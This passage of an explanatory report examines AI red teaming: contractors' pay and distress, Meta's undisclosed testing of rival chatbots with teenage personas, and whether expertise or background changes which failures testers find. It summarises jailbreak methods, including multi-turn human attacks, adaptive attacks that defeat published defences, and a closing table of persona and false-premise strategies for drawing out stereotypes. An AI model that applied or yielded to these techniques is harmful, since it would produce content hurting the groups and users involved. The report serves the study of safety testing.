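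All these rates are well above the roughly $15 an hour that Anthropic's crowdworkers could earn in 2022. But an hourly rate is a poor guide to yearly income when the work can stop at any time. Mercor has closed its *AI Red-Teamer* notice and now invites people to join a standing pool of data analysts instead. It contacts people in the pool when it has a project for them, which may take a week or several months. Mercor says it names the client in each invitation, although nobody told Katya who hers was.

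Pay is lower elsewhere, at least for data work in general. AFP reported in October 2025 that Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI, was offering experts $30 to $50 an hour. Another subsidiary, Remotasks, paid labellers about one US cent for tasks that could take hours. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, reports that they earned less for overtime. Nobody has published a survey of what contract red teamers earn.

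### Meta's Cannes project

Covalen, an outsourcing firm in Dublin, works mainly for Meta, moderating content on its platforms and training its AI. According to the Irish news site The Journal, Covalen's parent company is CPL, which belongs to the Japanese group Outsourcing Inc. A tester at Covalen may therefore do work for Meta but be separated from it by three other companies.

In June 2026, WIRED reported that Covalen had managed a project for Meta, internally named Cannes, in which hundreds of contractors posed as teenagers to test other companies' chatbots. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) describes how they created accounts with false ages, sent prompts and images to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, and recorded the replies in spreadsheets. One round, which ended in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. The project was still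 running on 21 April 2026.

WIRED examined one spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more were about eating disorders, and at least 239 were about sex or romance. Others dealt with drugs or contained racial slurs. Many were written in the voice of a child in crisis, such as a girl hiding an eating disorder from her parents. The contractors also tested how the chatbots handled pictures of pills, knives and nooses.

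Meta told WIRED that this kind of testing was "a responsible, industry-standard practice" that helped to make chatbots safe and suitable for young people. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) quotes a Covalen document that describes the work as "comprehensive AI safety benchmarking". Meta denied using the answers to train its own models, but the documents WIRED saw do not show what it did with them, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*.

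None of the three companies knew about the project. Character.AI said the project broke its terms of service, and OpenAI said it was looking into it. Google had not approved the tests and could not tell from the available information whether they had broken its rules. Rumman Chowdhury, whose organisation helped run the DEF CON contest, looked at sample prompts and rejected Meta's description, saying that a large, months-long operation with fake accounts posing as children was outside what the industry usually considers standard.

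Meta's defence is partly right. Testing how a chatbot treats a teenager in trouble requires sending it the kind of message such a teenager might write, and companies routinely compare their own products with competitors'. Meta also had its own problem to fix, since an internal document had revealed that its guidelines once allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. But red teaming is supposed to help the people responsible for a system fix it, and the contractors' work could not do that for ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI while their makers knew nothing about it.

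Former contractors told WIRED that they were uneasy about sexual prompts involving minors and worried that they might be creating or storing illegal material. One said they had seen "a lot of things I wish I hadn't".

Their employer, Covalen, was also cutting jobs. Its staff went on strike in January 2026 over union recognition and working conditions, according to TechCentral.ie's *Workers at Meta contractor Covalen to strike over union recognition* (2026). In April the company said that about 700 jobs in Dublin were at risk, on top of 300 redundancies announced in late 2025. Eurofound, a European Union agency, links the cuts to Meta's plan to rely less on outside suppliers for content moderation. The news digest Shopifreaks, in *Meta contractors at Dublin AI labeling firm Covalen protest layoffs* (2026), reports that the affected workers' tasks included writing prompts to get past safeguards.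 Many had worked there for less than two years and would receive no severance pay. The others were due the legal minimum of two weeks' pay for each year of service. Even these poor terms are better than those of a self-employed tester, who usually gets nothing when a project ends and has no union to call a strike.

### The comparison with content moderation

Covalen's staff moderate social media and test AI for the same client. Gillespie and three colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, argue that the two kinds of work have much more in common, and that red teaming is repeating the history of content moderation. Their essay, last revised in January 2026, draws on their earlier research and on published work, and reports no new study.

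In their account, social media platforms discovered that they needed moderators when users and journalists complained about the content. Employees made the first decisions, largely by instinct. One early rule was "Feel bad? Take it down". Companies then handed much of the work to contractors, whose non-disclosure agreements stopped them from talking about their working conditions. Some moderators developed post-traumatic stress disorder and sued. Most major platforms now offer psychological support and limit exposure to the worst material, but many were slow to do so.

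Gillespie and colleagues see AI developers taking the same route. The list of harms is almost identical, companies decide privately what counts as harmful, and they are moving the work from their own employees to outside firms, often overseas. When a firm splits a job into small pieces for people in many countries, it is hard to find out who did the work or to enforce their rights. Invited experts may receive prestige, free use of a model or a chance of a job instead of money.

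*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported an earlier precedent within AI, in which outsourced workers helped make ChatGPT less toxic for very low pay. Kenyan data workers have since organised through the Data Labelers Association, according to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026).

Specialist red teaming looks little like outsourced moderation in location and especially in pay. Mercor's red teaming notices offer at least $50 an hour, and the ones that list locations are limited to Europe and North America. The two kinds of work are much more alike in their insecurity and secrecy. Katya did not know who her client was, and the public learned of Cannes only through a leak to journalists or former workers willing to talk.

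Some red teamers also moderate content or label data. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who did content moderation, data labelling or red teaming. More than a third did at least two of these jobs, and only four of the nine red teamers did only red teaming.

### Inventing the harm

Unlike moderators, who judge material that others have made, red teamers have to produce it themselves. Gillespie and colleagues describe the task as playing a character such as a harasser or a terrorist, inventing a plan that this person might follow, and judging whether the model's answer would help. One tester told Zhang and colleagues about reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people there used language, then sharing this with the team.

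Red teaming can cause moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own moral code. Gillespie and colleagues compare it to the "loss of self" that some undercover police officers experience. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful material, the worse they could feel about themselves. Unlike content moderators, who have the satisfaction of removing such material, red teamers spend the day producing it and may never learn whether anyone fixed the problems they found.

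Another tester liked working from a ready-made list of prompts because they could think, "I didn't come up with this". This suggests that coming up with the prompts is a burden in addition to reading the answers.

In other respects, red teaming may be easier on workers than moderation. Moderators often see photographs and videos of real victims, while many testers read text about fictional people. Red teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey worked with harmful content for a median of 15 hours a week, while 61 per cent of the whole sample did so for 30 to 40 hours. The survey included only nine red teamers, too few to be conclusive, but research on full-time moderators may overstate the risk to testers who spend only part of their week on harmful content.

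### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, make the fullest case that red teaming threatens mental health. Seven of the nine authors are at Northwestern University and one is at Microsoft Research. They argue by comparing red teamers with actors, who play unpleasant characters; therapists, who have to think about harm all day; war photographers, who document it; and content moderators, who see it repeatedly. They did not survey or interview any testers.

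Pendse and colleagues argue that red teaming can be distressing even when the tester knows that nobody is getting hurt. They cite an experiment in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she got a memory test wrong. The volunteers knew she was not real but still showed physical signs of stress. Those who communicated with her only by text had a weaker reaction, though it was still above normal. This is good evidence that pretend cruelty can be upsetting for a short time, but it does not show that months of it cause lasting illness. Pendse and colleagues also cite research on soldiers who had killed and on slaughterhouse workers, but the harm in those cases was real, so the comparison with testing a chatbot is loose.

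Most of the direct evidence comes from *AURA*. Zhang and colleagues ran a survey and 22 interviews between June and August 2023, and seven of the interviewees did red teaming. Participants described guilt, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger in daily life. One said the work was "scarring [their] brain for money". On average, the 67 respondents reported milder effects. They rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5, between "fair" and "good", and seldom had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. Those with more weekly exposure slept worse, although this correlation does not show that exposure was the cause.

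The sample probably missed the people in the weakest position. All but one of the 67 worked full time, as employees or contractors, and the researchers found them partly through technology companies and their suppliers. The sample leaves out casual workers like Katya and anyone who had already left because of the work.

These publications are not independent. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-authored all three, Mary Gray co-authored two, and both Gillespie and colleagues and Pendse and colleagues rely on *AURA* for evidence about red teamers. Counting them as three separate findings would mostly count the same small group of testers more than once. By contrast, the workers in Anthropic's 2022 crowd generally felt positive about the task. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), which measured stress in testers from a stereotyped group, still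 describes psychological research on red teamers as limited.

Some red teamers suffer distress, and the reasons given for it are plausible, but nobody knows how many do or whether contractors suffer more than staff.

### Pressure to let the defenders win

Working conditions can also change what red teams find. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Two of them worked as testers for outsourcing firms, and both had come under pressure to go easy on the "blue team", the engineers who defend the system.

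One red teamer said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. The other worked on weather-forecasting software. His team found it could get into the underlying system and pause the sensors that supplied the data. Leaders at first liked the team's fake disaster reports and thought they might make good publicity, but then became furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

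An outsourcing firm depends on its client for the next contract, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing results. Two people are too few to show how often this happens, and some employees in the study described similar friction with their own managers. But if it is common, a client may get a good result because the testers held back, and readers of the final report could not tell.

Red teams also tended to have little standing in their organisations. One consisted of four part-time interns, and another project had six junior testers and seventeen senior engineers. One of the outsourcing firms recruited aggressive users of AI systems and placed them among its professional testers.

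Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. The tester who had worked on the weather software said, "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". A woman at an e-commerce company said managers had gradually shifted the job of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. That allegation rests largely on her account, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women. Five of the others were university researchers, and more than half of the participants had under a year's experience. The study is more useful for identifying possible problems than for estimating how common they are.

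### Protections, proposed and adopted

Pendse and colleagues take many of their proposals from the theatre. Actors use "de-roling" exercises to step out of a character after a performance, and discuss with one another how the part made them feel. Red teamers could do something similar by attacking models from a separate computer account and talking with colleagues afterwards. Non-disclosure agreements usually cover the weaknesses testers find but may not cover their feelings, so testers from rival companies might be able to support each other.

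Other proposals would have employers vary testers' assignments, pay former testers and moderators to act as peer supporters, and tell testers which safeguards resulted from their work. Zhang and colleagues want recruits to learn what they will see before they accept a job. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) suggests that testers may find it easier to write about an attacker in the third person than to speak as one, although the results may then be less like what real users experience.

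The most ambitious proposal is a professional body similar to the American actors' union, which could bargain for paid recovery time and help contract workers get health insurance. This would help self-employed testers more than coping techniques such as breathing exercises. It would also be the hardest proposal to achieve, because people who compete for short projects have little bargaining power.

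Offering therapy may not be enough. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. Workers may fear that a counsellor will report to their employer, or feel unable to take the time. Gillespie and colleagues criticise event organisers who concluded that nobody had needed help because nobody had visited the therapists on call. Pendse and colleagues cite a study in which moderators who talked to their coworkers were less distressed, while using mental health services made no significant difference. People in distress are more likely to seek out these services, so the result doesn't prove that the services failed.

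Employers are known to have adopted few protections. Anthropic warned its 2022 crowdworkers about the content, let them choose topics they could tolerate, and asked how the work had affected them. In its 2024 paper on outside testing, OpenAI recognises the importance of mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent, but this statement of principle is weaker evidence than a description of what testers received would be. Mercor lists several sensitive subjects in its *AI Safety Red Teamer* notice but does not mention psychological support.

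Best of AI's *Docs show how freelancers test AI by creating 'harmful' prompts* (2025) summarizes a Business Insider story about leaked documents. It says that Scale AI freelancers writing prompts on subjects such as suicide and terrorism could get wellness support, but could not opt out of a risk category once they had been assigned to it.

In January 2025, contract workers sued Scale AI, Outlier and Smart Ecosystem in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies did not warn them how disturbing the work would be and that it caused them severe psychological harm (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit*). The case, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, was still before the court when the National Law Review discussed it that August.

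Automation could reduce the number of people who have to do this work, but it may not improve the remaining jobs. Pendse and colleagues expect human testers to be left with the material that automated tools handle badly, which may be stranger and more disturbing than what they see now. Gillespie and colleagues add that automation may make the remaining work even less visible and draw resources away from protecting the people who still do it. At a 2026 workshop, Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues set out to find ways to increase the volume of testing while protecting testers (*Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*).

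## Does expertise change which failures are found?

Mercor wants red teamers with a degree and five years' experience, and Microsoft put a neuroscientist on its red team. Both companies evidently expect such people to find failures that others would miss. The published evidence for this is weaker than the job notices suggest, and it varies by skill.

Field knowledge is what a nurse, broker or chemist knows about their field. Attacking skill is the ability to get an AI model to do what its developer trained it not to do, and people usually learn it by practice. Conventional security skill is the ability to break into computers and networks. People can have one of these without the others, like the Melbourne lawyer who led Gray Swan's original Arena.

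### Doctors and chatbots

Much of the detailed evidence on field knowledge comes from medicine. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, describe an event for 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals. Each team included at least one doctor and one computer scientist or engineer, and wrote requests that a doctor might make. The 376 prompts went to three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and later to GPT-4o. Reviewers judged 20.1 per cent of the 1,504 replies inappropriate, and about half of those contained factual errors. Newer models were not always safer, as GPT-3.5 had given acceptable answers to 81 prompts that a later model got wrong.

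Some of these failures took medical training to notice. One patient's notes mentioned "SCDs", compression devices that help prevent blood clots, but the model wrote that the patient was receiving nothing to prevent clots. In another case, the model ruled out a type of heart attack because the patient's heart trace was normal, although signs can take hours to appear on the trace. Other failures needed no medical training to catch, such as a reply that added 280 days to 1 September and got 30 November. Checking whether celebrities had had the illnesses ChatGPT attributed to them took patience more than medical training.

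Chang and colleagues observed that medical participants contributed realistic and ethically difficult cases, while technical participants knew how to test the models' limits. The researchers did not sort the failures by who could have spotted them, and because every team was mixed, nobody can tell what the doctors would have found alone or what the engineers would have missed without them. Six medical students made the final judgements, with two reviewing each reply and a third settling disagreements.

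*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports on a similar workshop in August 2024. The 46 participants, 18 with a clinical background, worked in 12 groups that each included a clinical expert. The groups began by asking a clinician to describe their work, then looked for places where a chatbot might help and tested it there. In about two hours they found 32 prompts that drew potentially harmful answers.

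One group gave GPT-4o the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and the model described a significant improvement. A layperson could see that the pictures were identical, but might never have thought of the test. In another case, a group told GPT-4o to act as a joint replacement surgeon, and it suggested a knee replacement for a 79-year-old whose symptoms pointed to sciatica or an inflamed kneecap. Most people without medical training would have had no reason to question the suggestion.

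When the organisers reran all the prompts two to four months later, many of the failures did not recur, in some cases even on the same model. The groups reported only failures, so the results don't show how often the models failed. Balazadeh and colleagues argue that clinicians can identify weaknesses that developers may not recognise. This is plausible, but the workshop had no group of developers working without a clinician for comparison.

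#### Recognising a bad answer

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, come closer to isolating the role of expertise in judging replies, because their study required no skill at attacking models. They took 222 common health questions from search-engine suggestions and typed them into four chatbots, mostly in late 2024. Physicians then rated the 888 replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. They judged 21.6 per cent of Claude's replies and 43.2 per cent of Llama's to be problematic, with Gemini and GPT-4o in between. They rated about 5 per cent of Claude's replies unsafe, compared with about 13 per cent of Llama's and GPT-4o's. All four models are now well out of date.

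When a user asked how to get mucus out of a child's throat, GPT-4o suggested offering water without asking the child's age. Water can kill a young infant, although the suggestion sounds harmless. When a user asked how to treat sciatica in pregnancy, the chatbot accepted the diagnosis and did not mention that back pain can be a sign of early labour. The most common fault in the study was failing to ask about the patient's history. It is hard to notice an omission without knowing what the answer should include, so this is good evidence that medical training helps people recognise failures.

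The study doesn't show how much medical expertise helps in finding failures, because no laypeople rated the same replies. Laypeople might have caught some of the same problems, since many parents know not to give a newborn water. Only one physician rated each reply, so some of the problems may reflect one doctor's opinion.

Clinicians who count as experts may not specialize in the subject being tested. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of earlier tests, includes a study of advice on acid reflux in which the clinicians who designed and assessed the test were not gastroenterologists.

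### Rules that outsiders don't know

In finance, an answer can do harm by breaking a rule that most people have never heard of. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the risks for investment firms, brokers and the companies that sell them software. For example, an AI assistant that produces no offensive language or dangerous instructions might still use confidential information that could move a share price, or write marketing material that leaves out something important.

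General-purpose safety categories fit such cases badly. Gehrmann and colleagues at Bloomberg point to a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that accepts financial advice as long as the model adds a disclaimer. A disclaimer may not satisfy the rules for a firm with a legal duty to put its client's interests first. They also tested open-source guardrails, programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs, on examples collected through red teaming. The guardrails missed most of the risks on the researchers' list.

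This compares software with a list of risks written for one industry, so it does not show what a tester without financial training would have found. Such a tester might do fairly well with the list, just as Microsoft's testers use written guidelines to judge how a chatbot treats someone in distress. Some field knowledge can be written down, and an organisation may then need its specialists mainly to write the list and settle hard cases.

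### Who builds the standard tests

Specialists often have no part in writing the tests. Many researchers test models with shared collections of attack prompts. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* is based on interviews with 22 people who build or reuse these collections. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. None reported working with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming language models, although one had worked with biologists on drug discovery.

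One interviewee said that machines could not reliably judge some subjects, such as how to make poison gas, and that professionals needed to check the answers for accuracy. Others had trouble with less technical questions. A researcher working abroad was unsure whether to count prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known collection because he disagreed with their labels.

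The interviewees' training also affected what they looked for. Twenty treated red teaming as a search for efficient ways to find successful attacks among an enormous number of possible prompts. The other two treated it as detecting particular kinds of bad content, such as hate speech. Nineteen worked only with single messages, although some attacks succeed only over a longer conversation. Those who reused a collection usually adopted its definition of harm and rarely questioned it.

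The study does not show that outside experts would have found more. It is also weak evidence about the companies, since only three of the 22 participants worked in industry, and developers hire outside experts for their own tests. But the researchers invited people partly based on how often their work had been downloaded or cited, so computer scientists' assumptions about harm have probably spread well beyond this group.

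### Novices and practised attackers

At least one experiment has given the same task to people with different levels of attacking skill. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 92 people tried to get GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to write a believable fake news story. Half had rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at five or below out of ten, and half at six or above. The researchers let some people in each half use ChatGPT as a helper and forbade it to the rest, which made four groups of 23. Everyone had unlimited tries, could stop at any time and received a $15 gift card.

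The self-described experts tended to get more detailed stories and succeed more often, while some novices failed every time. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, which never worked. Only 11 of the 46 experts tried this. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference.

But most of the experts imitated existing jailbreaks, often reusing the same key words. The researchers found the novices' prompts more diverse and noticed a new type of attack among them, which worked at least once for everyone who tried it. The researchers suggest that the novices were freer to invent because they had seen fewer examples. If so, an organiser who recruits only experts will get more successful attacks but may miss some failures that novices would find.

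The study tested one request on one model that is now very old, and participants rated their own expertise. Nearly two thirds were aged 18 to 25. Because people chose when to stop, the experts may have scored higher partly by trying for longer. The finding about diversity is more tentative than the finding about success because it depends on how the researchers interpreted the prompts.

It does lend some support to an argument for public testing. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) suggests that members of the public can reveal real-world failures and unintended uses that expert red teamers may not anticipate, for instance in other cultures or languages. It is a position paper with no data on this point, and several of its authors worked at Humane Intelligence, which organises public tests.

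### People and automated attackers

In 2024, experienced human testers got past defences far more often than the automated attacks that researchers commonly used. Li and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that human testers succeeded on more than 70 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests, against defences for which the reported success rates of automated attacks were below 10 per cent. The human testers could hold a conversation with the model, while the automated attacks were limited to a single message. This difference explains some of the gap, but the study does not show how much.

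*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against automated attackers that could adapt to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The researchers also held a contest with a $20,000 prize fund, in which over 500 people took part and together broke every defence they faced. Automated attackers had largely caught up with people, who still had the better record. But that record came from a crowd competing for money, and one skilled person might not have matched it.

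Automated testers are now much faster than people. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system that takes a goal in ordinary language, then builds and runs the attacks. In about three hours it ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout toward 68 goals, and about 85 per cent succeeded. Its developers say this work used to take weeks because people spent more time connecting pieces of software than testing the model.

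This system ran 7,727 trials in an afternoon, which no human team could do. But someone still had to choose the 68 goals, and the system itself classified 232 of its findings as critical. To find out whether it can also replace a skilled tester's judgement, researchers would have to give skilled testers the same goals, time and access, then compare how many different, serious failures each side found. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison on an AI model in 2026.

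In their January 2026 paper on success rates, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues still considered manual work critical for discovering new kinds of attack. They also warned that automated red teaming blurs into ordinary benchmarking, where the tester already knows what to look for.

#### Automating the doctor

Researchers have also tried to automate field knowledge. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes tests of 15 models in which AI agents opened with a plausible health question, then changed their approach after each reply. The agents looked for problems with reliability, privacy and bias, and a separate group of agents checked answers for factual errors.

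This takes over two jobs that clinicians did in the workshops, devising tests and judging answers. The automated judging is harder to trust. Draelos and colleagues cite research in which automated quality scores agreed poorly with medical experts' judgements of safety. They also criticise HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, because it penalises unsafe advice only if a clinician has already listed it as unsafe for that question. There are endless ways to give bad medical advice, so no list can cover them all. A model that knows more medicine may judge answers better without a list, but showing this would require new comparisons with doctors.

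### Breaking into ordinary computers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) directly compares people and AI on conventional security skill, although the target was a computer network and not an AI model. Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. An agent system called ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82 per cent of its reports were correct. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional.

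ARTEMIS was the researchers' own system, and existing agents did worse than most of the human participants. AI agents also raised more false alarms and had trouble with graphical interfaces. These results are now a year old and are more likely to understate than overstate what agents can do.

AI products run on ordinary computers, so the comparison matters for red teaming too. Finding a flaw like the outdated video-processing component that Microsoft's team discovered takes security skill, which an AI agent may now be able to supply.

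Security knowledge also helps in judging what a model has produced. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain how Scale AI tests whether a model will help with a cyberattack. Graders first rate the request without seeing the answer, then ask how much the user would still have to do to cause harm. A user who gets working code only has to find a target, but one who gets an explanation has to write the code as well.

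Scale has cyber experts judge what coding agents build, because a grader who cannot tell working code from broken code will misjudge it. But Scale used a language model as the judge when it compared six models on 1,849 prompts. The share of replies that broke the rules ranged from under 1 per cent for the two best models to 44 per cent for the worst. Scale sells this kind of testing. Oathout and colleagues argue for expert judges but do not compare the experts' verdicts with those of other judges.

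### Why success rates are a poor measure of skill

An attack's success rate depends on the judge as well as the attacker, so comparing the rates of experts and everyone else may not measure the value of expertise alone.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported success rates. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the matter to the program that judged the replies. Thirteen of the papers used human judges, often alongside automated ones.

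The researchers then had eight automated judges from these papers mark the same 2,080 replies, which came from running two kinds of attack on two Llama models with 520 harmful requests each time. The first author also marked by hand all 1,040 replies from the less successful attack. By her count, the attack worked about as often on Llama 2 (4.2 per cent of the time) as on Llama 3 (5.0 per cent).

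The automated judges gave rates between 1.9 and 7.7 per cent for that attack. Two of them disagreed about which model was safer:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First author, by hand | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer mainly because it missed successful requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI's tool made Llama 3 look more dangerous because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The gap measured with OpenAI's tool remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but the HarmBench gap did not.

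Even with a single judge, the success rate can vary widely depending on which scores count as a success. One judge scored each reply from 1 to 5. The rate was 4.6 per cent when the researchers counted scores of 3 or more, and 1.3 per cent when they counted only 5s.

These differences could easily make an expert look worse than a novice. Suppose a layperson gets a model to write ten poison recipes that wouldn't work, and a chemist gets one that would. A judge that counts anything except a refusal as a success gives the layperson ten successes and the chemist one, even though the chemist has found the more serious problem.

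The judge's knowledge also affects which failures are recorded. Wan and colleagues noticed during the marking that someone who can program can tell whether code would work, but may believe an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. A study that uses the same non-specialist judge for every tester could therefore miss the failures that specialists are good at finding.

One person did the hand marking, and the researchers treat those marks as a reference point, not as the truth. The models were old, and the requests all came from one collection. Wan and Alvarado Garcia also worked on the interview study, so the two publications' similar findings about borrowed definitions are not fully independent. The automated judges' disagreement does not depend on either point, since they all marked identical replies.

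### Time, pay, access and instructions

Testers with different expertise usually differ in other ways that affect what they find. Groups at the medical workshop had two hours, while contestants in Gray Swan's agent contest had almost a month. A contestant who is paid only for success has more reason than a salaried employee to drop an idea that isn't working. Insiders may know how a model works or see it before its safeguards are in place. Anthropic's staff had several such advantages over its 2022 crowdworkers, so the attack that only the staff found is weak evidence of greater skill. In Feffer and colleagues' simulations, changing the instructions changed the success rate even though the attacker stayed the same.

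A better test would give laypeople, doctors and practised attackers the same medical chatbot, with equal time, pay, access and instructions. They would work alone, and a panel of doctors would count the distinct failures and rate their severity without knowing who had written what. *Don't Listen To Me* did part of this for attacking skill. No such experiment seems to have been published for field knowledge, although it would not be hard to arrange. Balazadeh and colleagues had 18 people with a clinical background and 28 without in the same room, and could have let some of them work separately.

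## Does the diversity of testers change which failures are found?

People who call for more diverse red teams usually mean diversity of background, such as race, gender, class, language or country. Anthropic could not tell whether background mattered in its 2022 crowd, because it had no way to connect a worker's background with that worker's attacks. Later researchers have looked at this more directly, and their results so far suggest that background helps people recognise a harmful reply more than it helps them provoke one.

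### Matching testers to the group under attack

The best evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), which studied attacking a chatbot and judging its replies as separate tasks. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models, and 286 people judged the results. Many of the 313 participants did both. All of them lived in the United States and earned at least a living wage for their time, so they had no financial reason to rush.

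A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by filling in a template. The instructions told the tester which rule to make the model break, how hard to push, and what kind of user to imitate, but let the tester choose the topic. If the rule was about hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target by race, gender or both, such as Black women. In-group testers, who belonged to the targeted group, carried out about half of these attacks. The average conversation lasted about 16 turns.

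Two raters then judged on a four-point scale whether the model had broken the rule, and explained why. For attacks on a group, the raters normally belonged to that group. If their scores differed by at least two points, a third rater, matched in the same way, read both explanations and gave another score. To check whether the matching mattered, the researchers also had outsiders rate some of the conversations that attacked a group. In-group raters alone judged 59 per cent of these conversations, outsiders alone judged 24 per cent, and both judged 17 per cent.

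The table shows how often raters decided the model had broken a rule and how often attackers succeeded. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.

| | In-group | Outsiders | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, hate speech | 50% | 41% | under 0.01 |
| Raters, stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Raters, both rules together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |
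| Attackers, breaking the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attackers, breaking any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

The paper's main text gives the outsiders' combined rate as 30 per cent, but its tables give 39 and 38. Even 39 looks slightly low, because a combined rate should fall between the rates for the two rules. The true gap between in-group raters and outsiders is probably nearer 5 percentage points than 15.

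Most of that gap comes from hate speech. If the difference held in general, outsiders would flag about 90 fewer hate-speech conversations in every thousand than in-group raters. The two groups also differed in what they counted as a violation. In-group raters more often objected when the model alluded to their group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype. Outsiders were more likely to pass a reply because it contained a disclaimer, but also more likely to fault the model for leaving a user's prejudice unchallenged.

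It is roughly right to say, as other researchers have, that in-group raters judged the same conversations more harmful than out-group raters did. But most of the conversations were rated by only one of the two groups, so some of the gap could come from differences between the conversations.

There is also no independent standard for checking the raters' judgments. Weidinger and colleagues treat belonging to a group as a form of expertise, and argue that the people a remark is about have the most legitimate say in whether it is offensive. On that view, outsiders miss real failures, but someone who rejects it could say that in-group raters have a lower threshold for offense. The percentages fit both views, although the in-group raters' attention to indirect references suggests that they sometimes noticed things outsiders overlooked.

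#### What the instructions took away

In the study, attackers who belonged to the targeted group were not significantly better than outsiders at making the model break rules. But the instructions specified which group to target and which rule to break. A tester's background might matter most in thinking of a group or a prejudice that nobody else had considered, and testers had little opportunity to do that in this study.

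*STAR* also showed how much organisers can influence what testers cover by assigning subjects. The most common themes in its conversations were gender stereotypes and racial bias, as the researchers had intended. Testers had much more freedom in Anthropic's 2022 exercise and at DEF CON, but they still clustered around a few subjects. The most common themes in Anthropic's data included requests for help with malicious acts and sexually explicit stories, while those at DEF CON included passwords and personal data.

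Because the program combined race and gender systematically, the researchers could also see that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. They had found no significant difference when they compared races or genders separately. The finding came from the design of the instructions, which an organiser could use with any group of testers, though someone still has to know which groups and prejudices to include in the template.

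### Attacking one's own stereotype

Some prejudices are hard for outsiders to recognise because they look like fair judgements. In South Korea, *jibangdae* is a derogatory word for universities outside the Seoul area. Many people assume their graduates are less able, and defend the assumption as a matter of merit. Researchers at KAIST studied this prejudice in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*.

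In one study, 20 students and graduates who had experienced a stereotype tried to get a chatbot they already knew to express it. Most chose ChatGPT. After a 20-minute introduction, they worked for 45 minutes and could use prompt templates if they wanted. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

The researchers sorted the attempts by strategy. Some attempts used more than one, so the numbers add up to more than 82.

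| Strategy | Attempts | Judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model a prejudiced character to play | 37 | 26 |
| State a biased premise and invite agreement | 25 | 17 |
| Ask for a factual report of what people think | 16 | 7 |
| Describe a scene in which someone discriminates | 11 | 9 |
| Push for harsher language | 9 | 9 |
| Give a harmless-sounding reason for the request | 6 | 6 |

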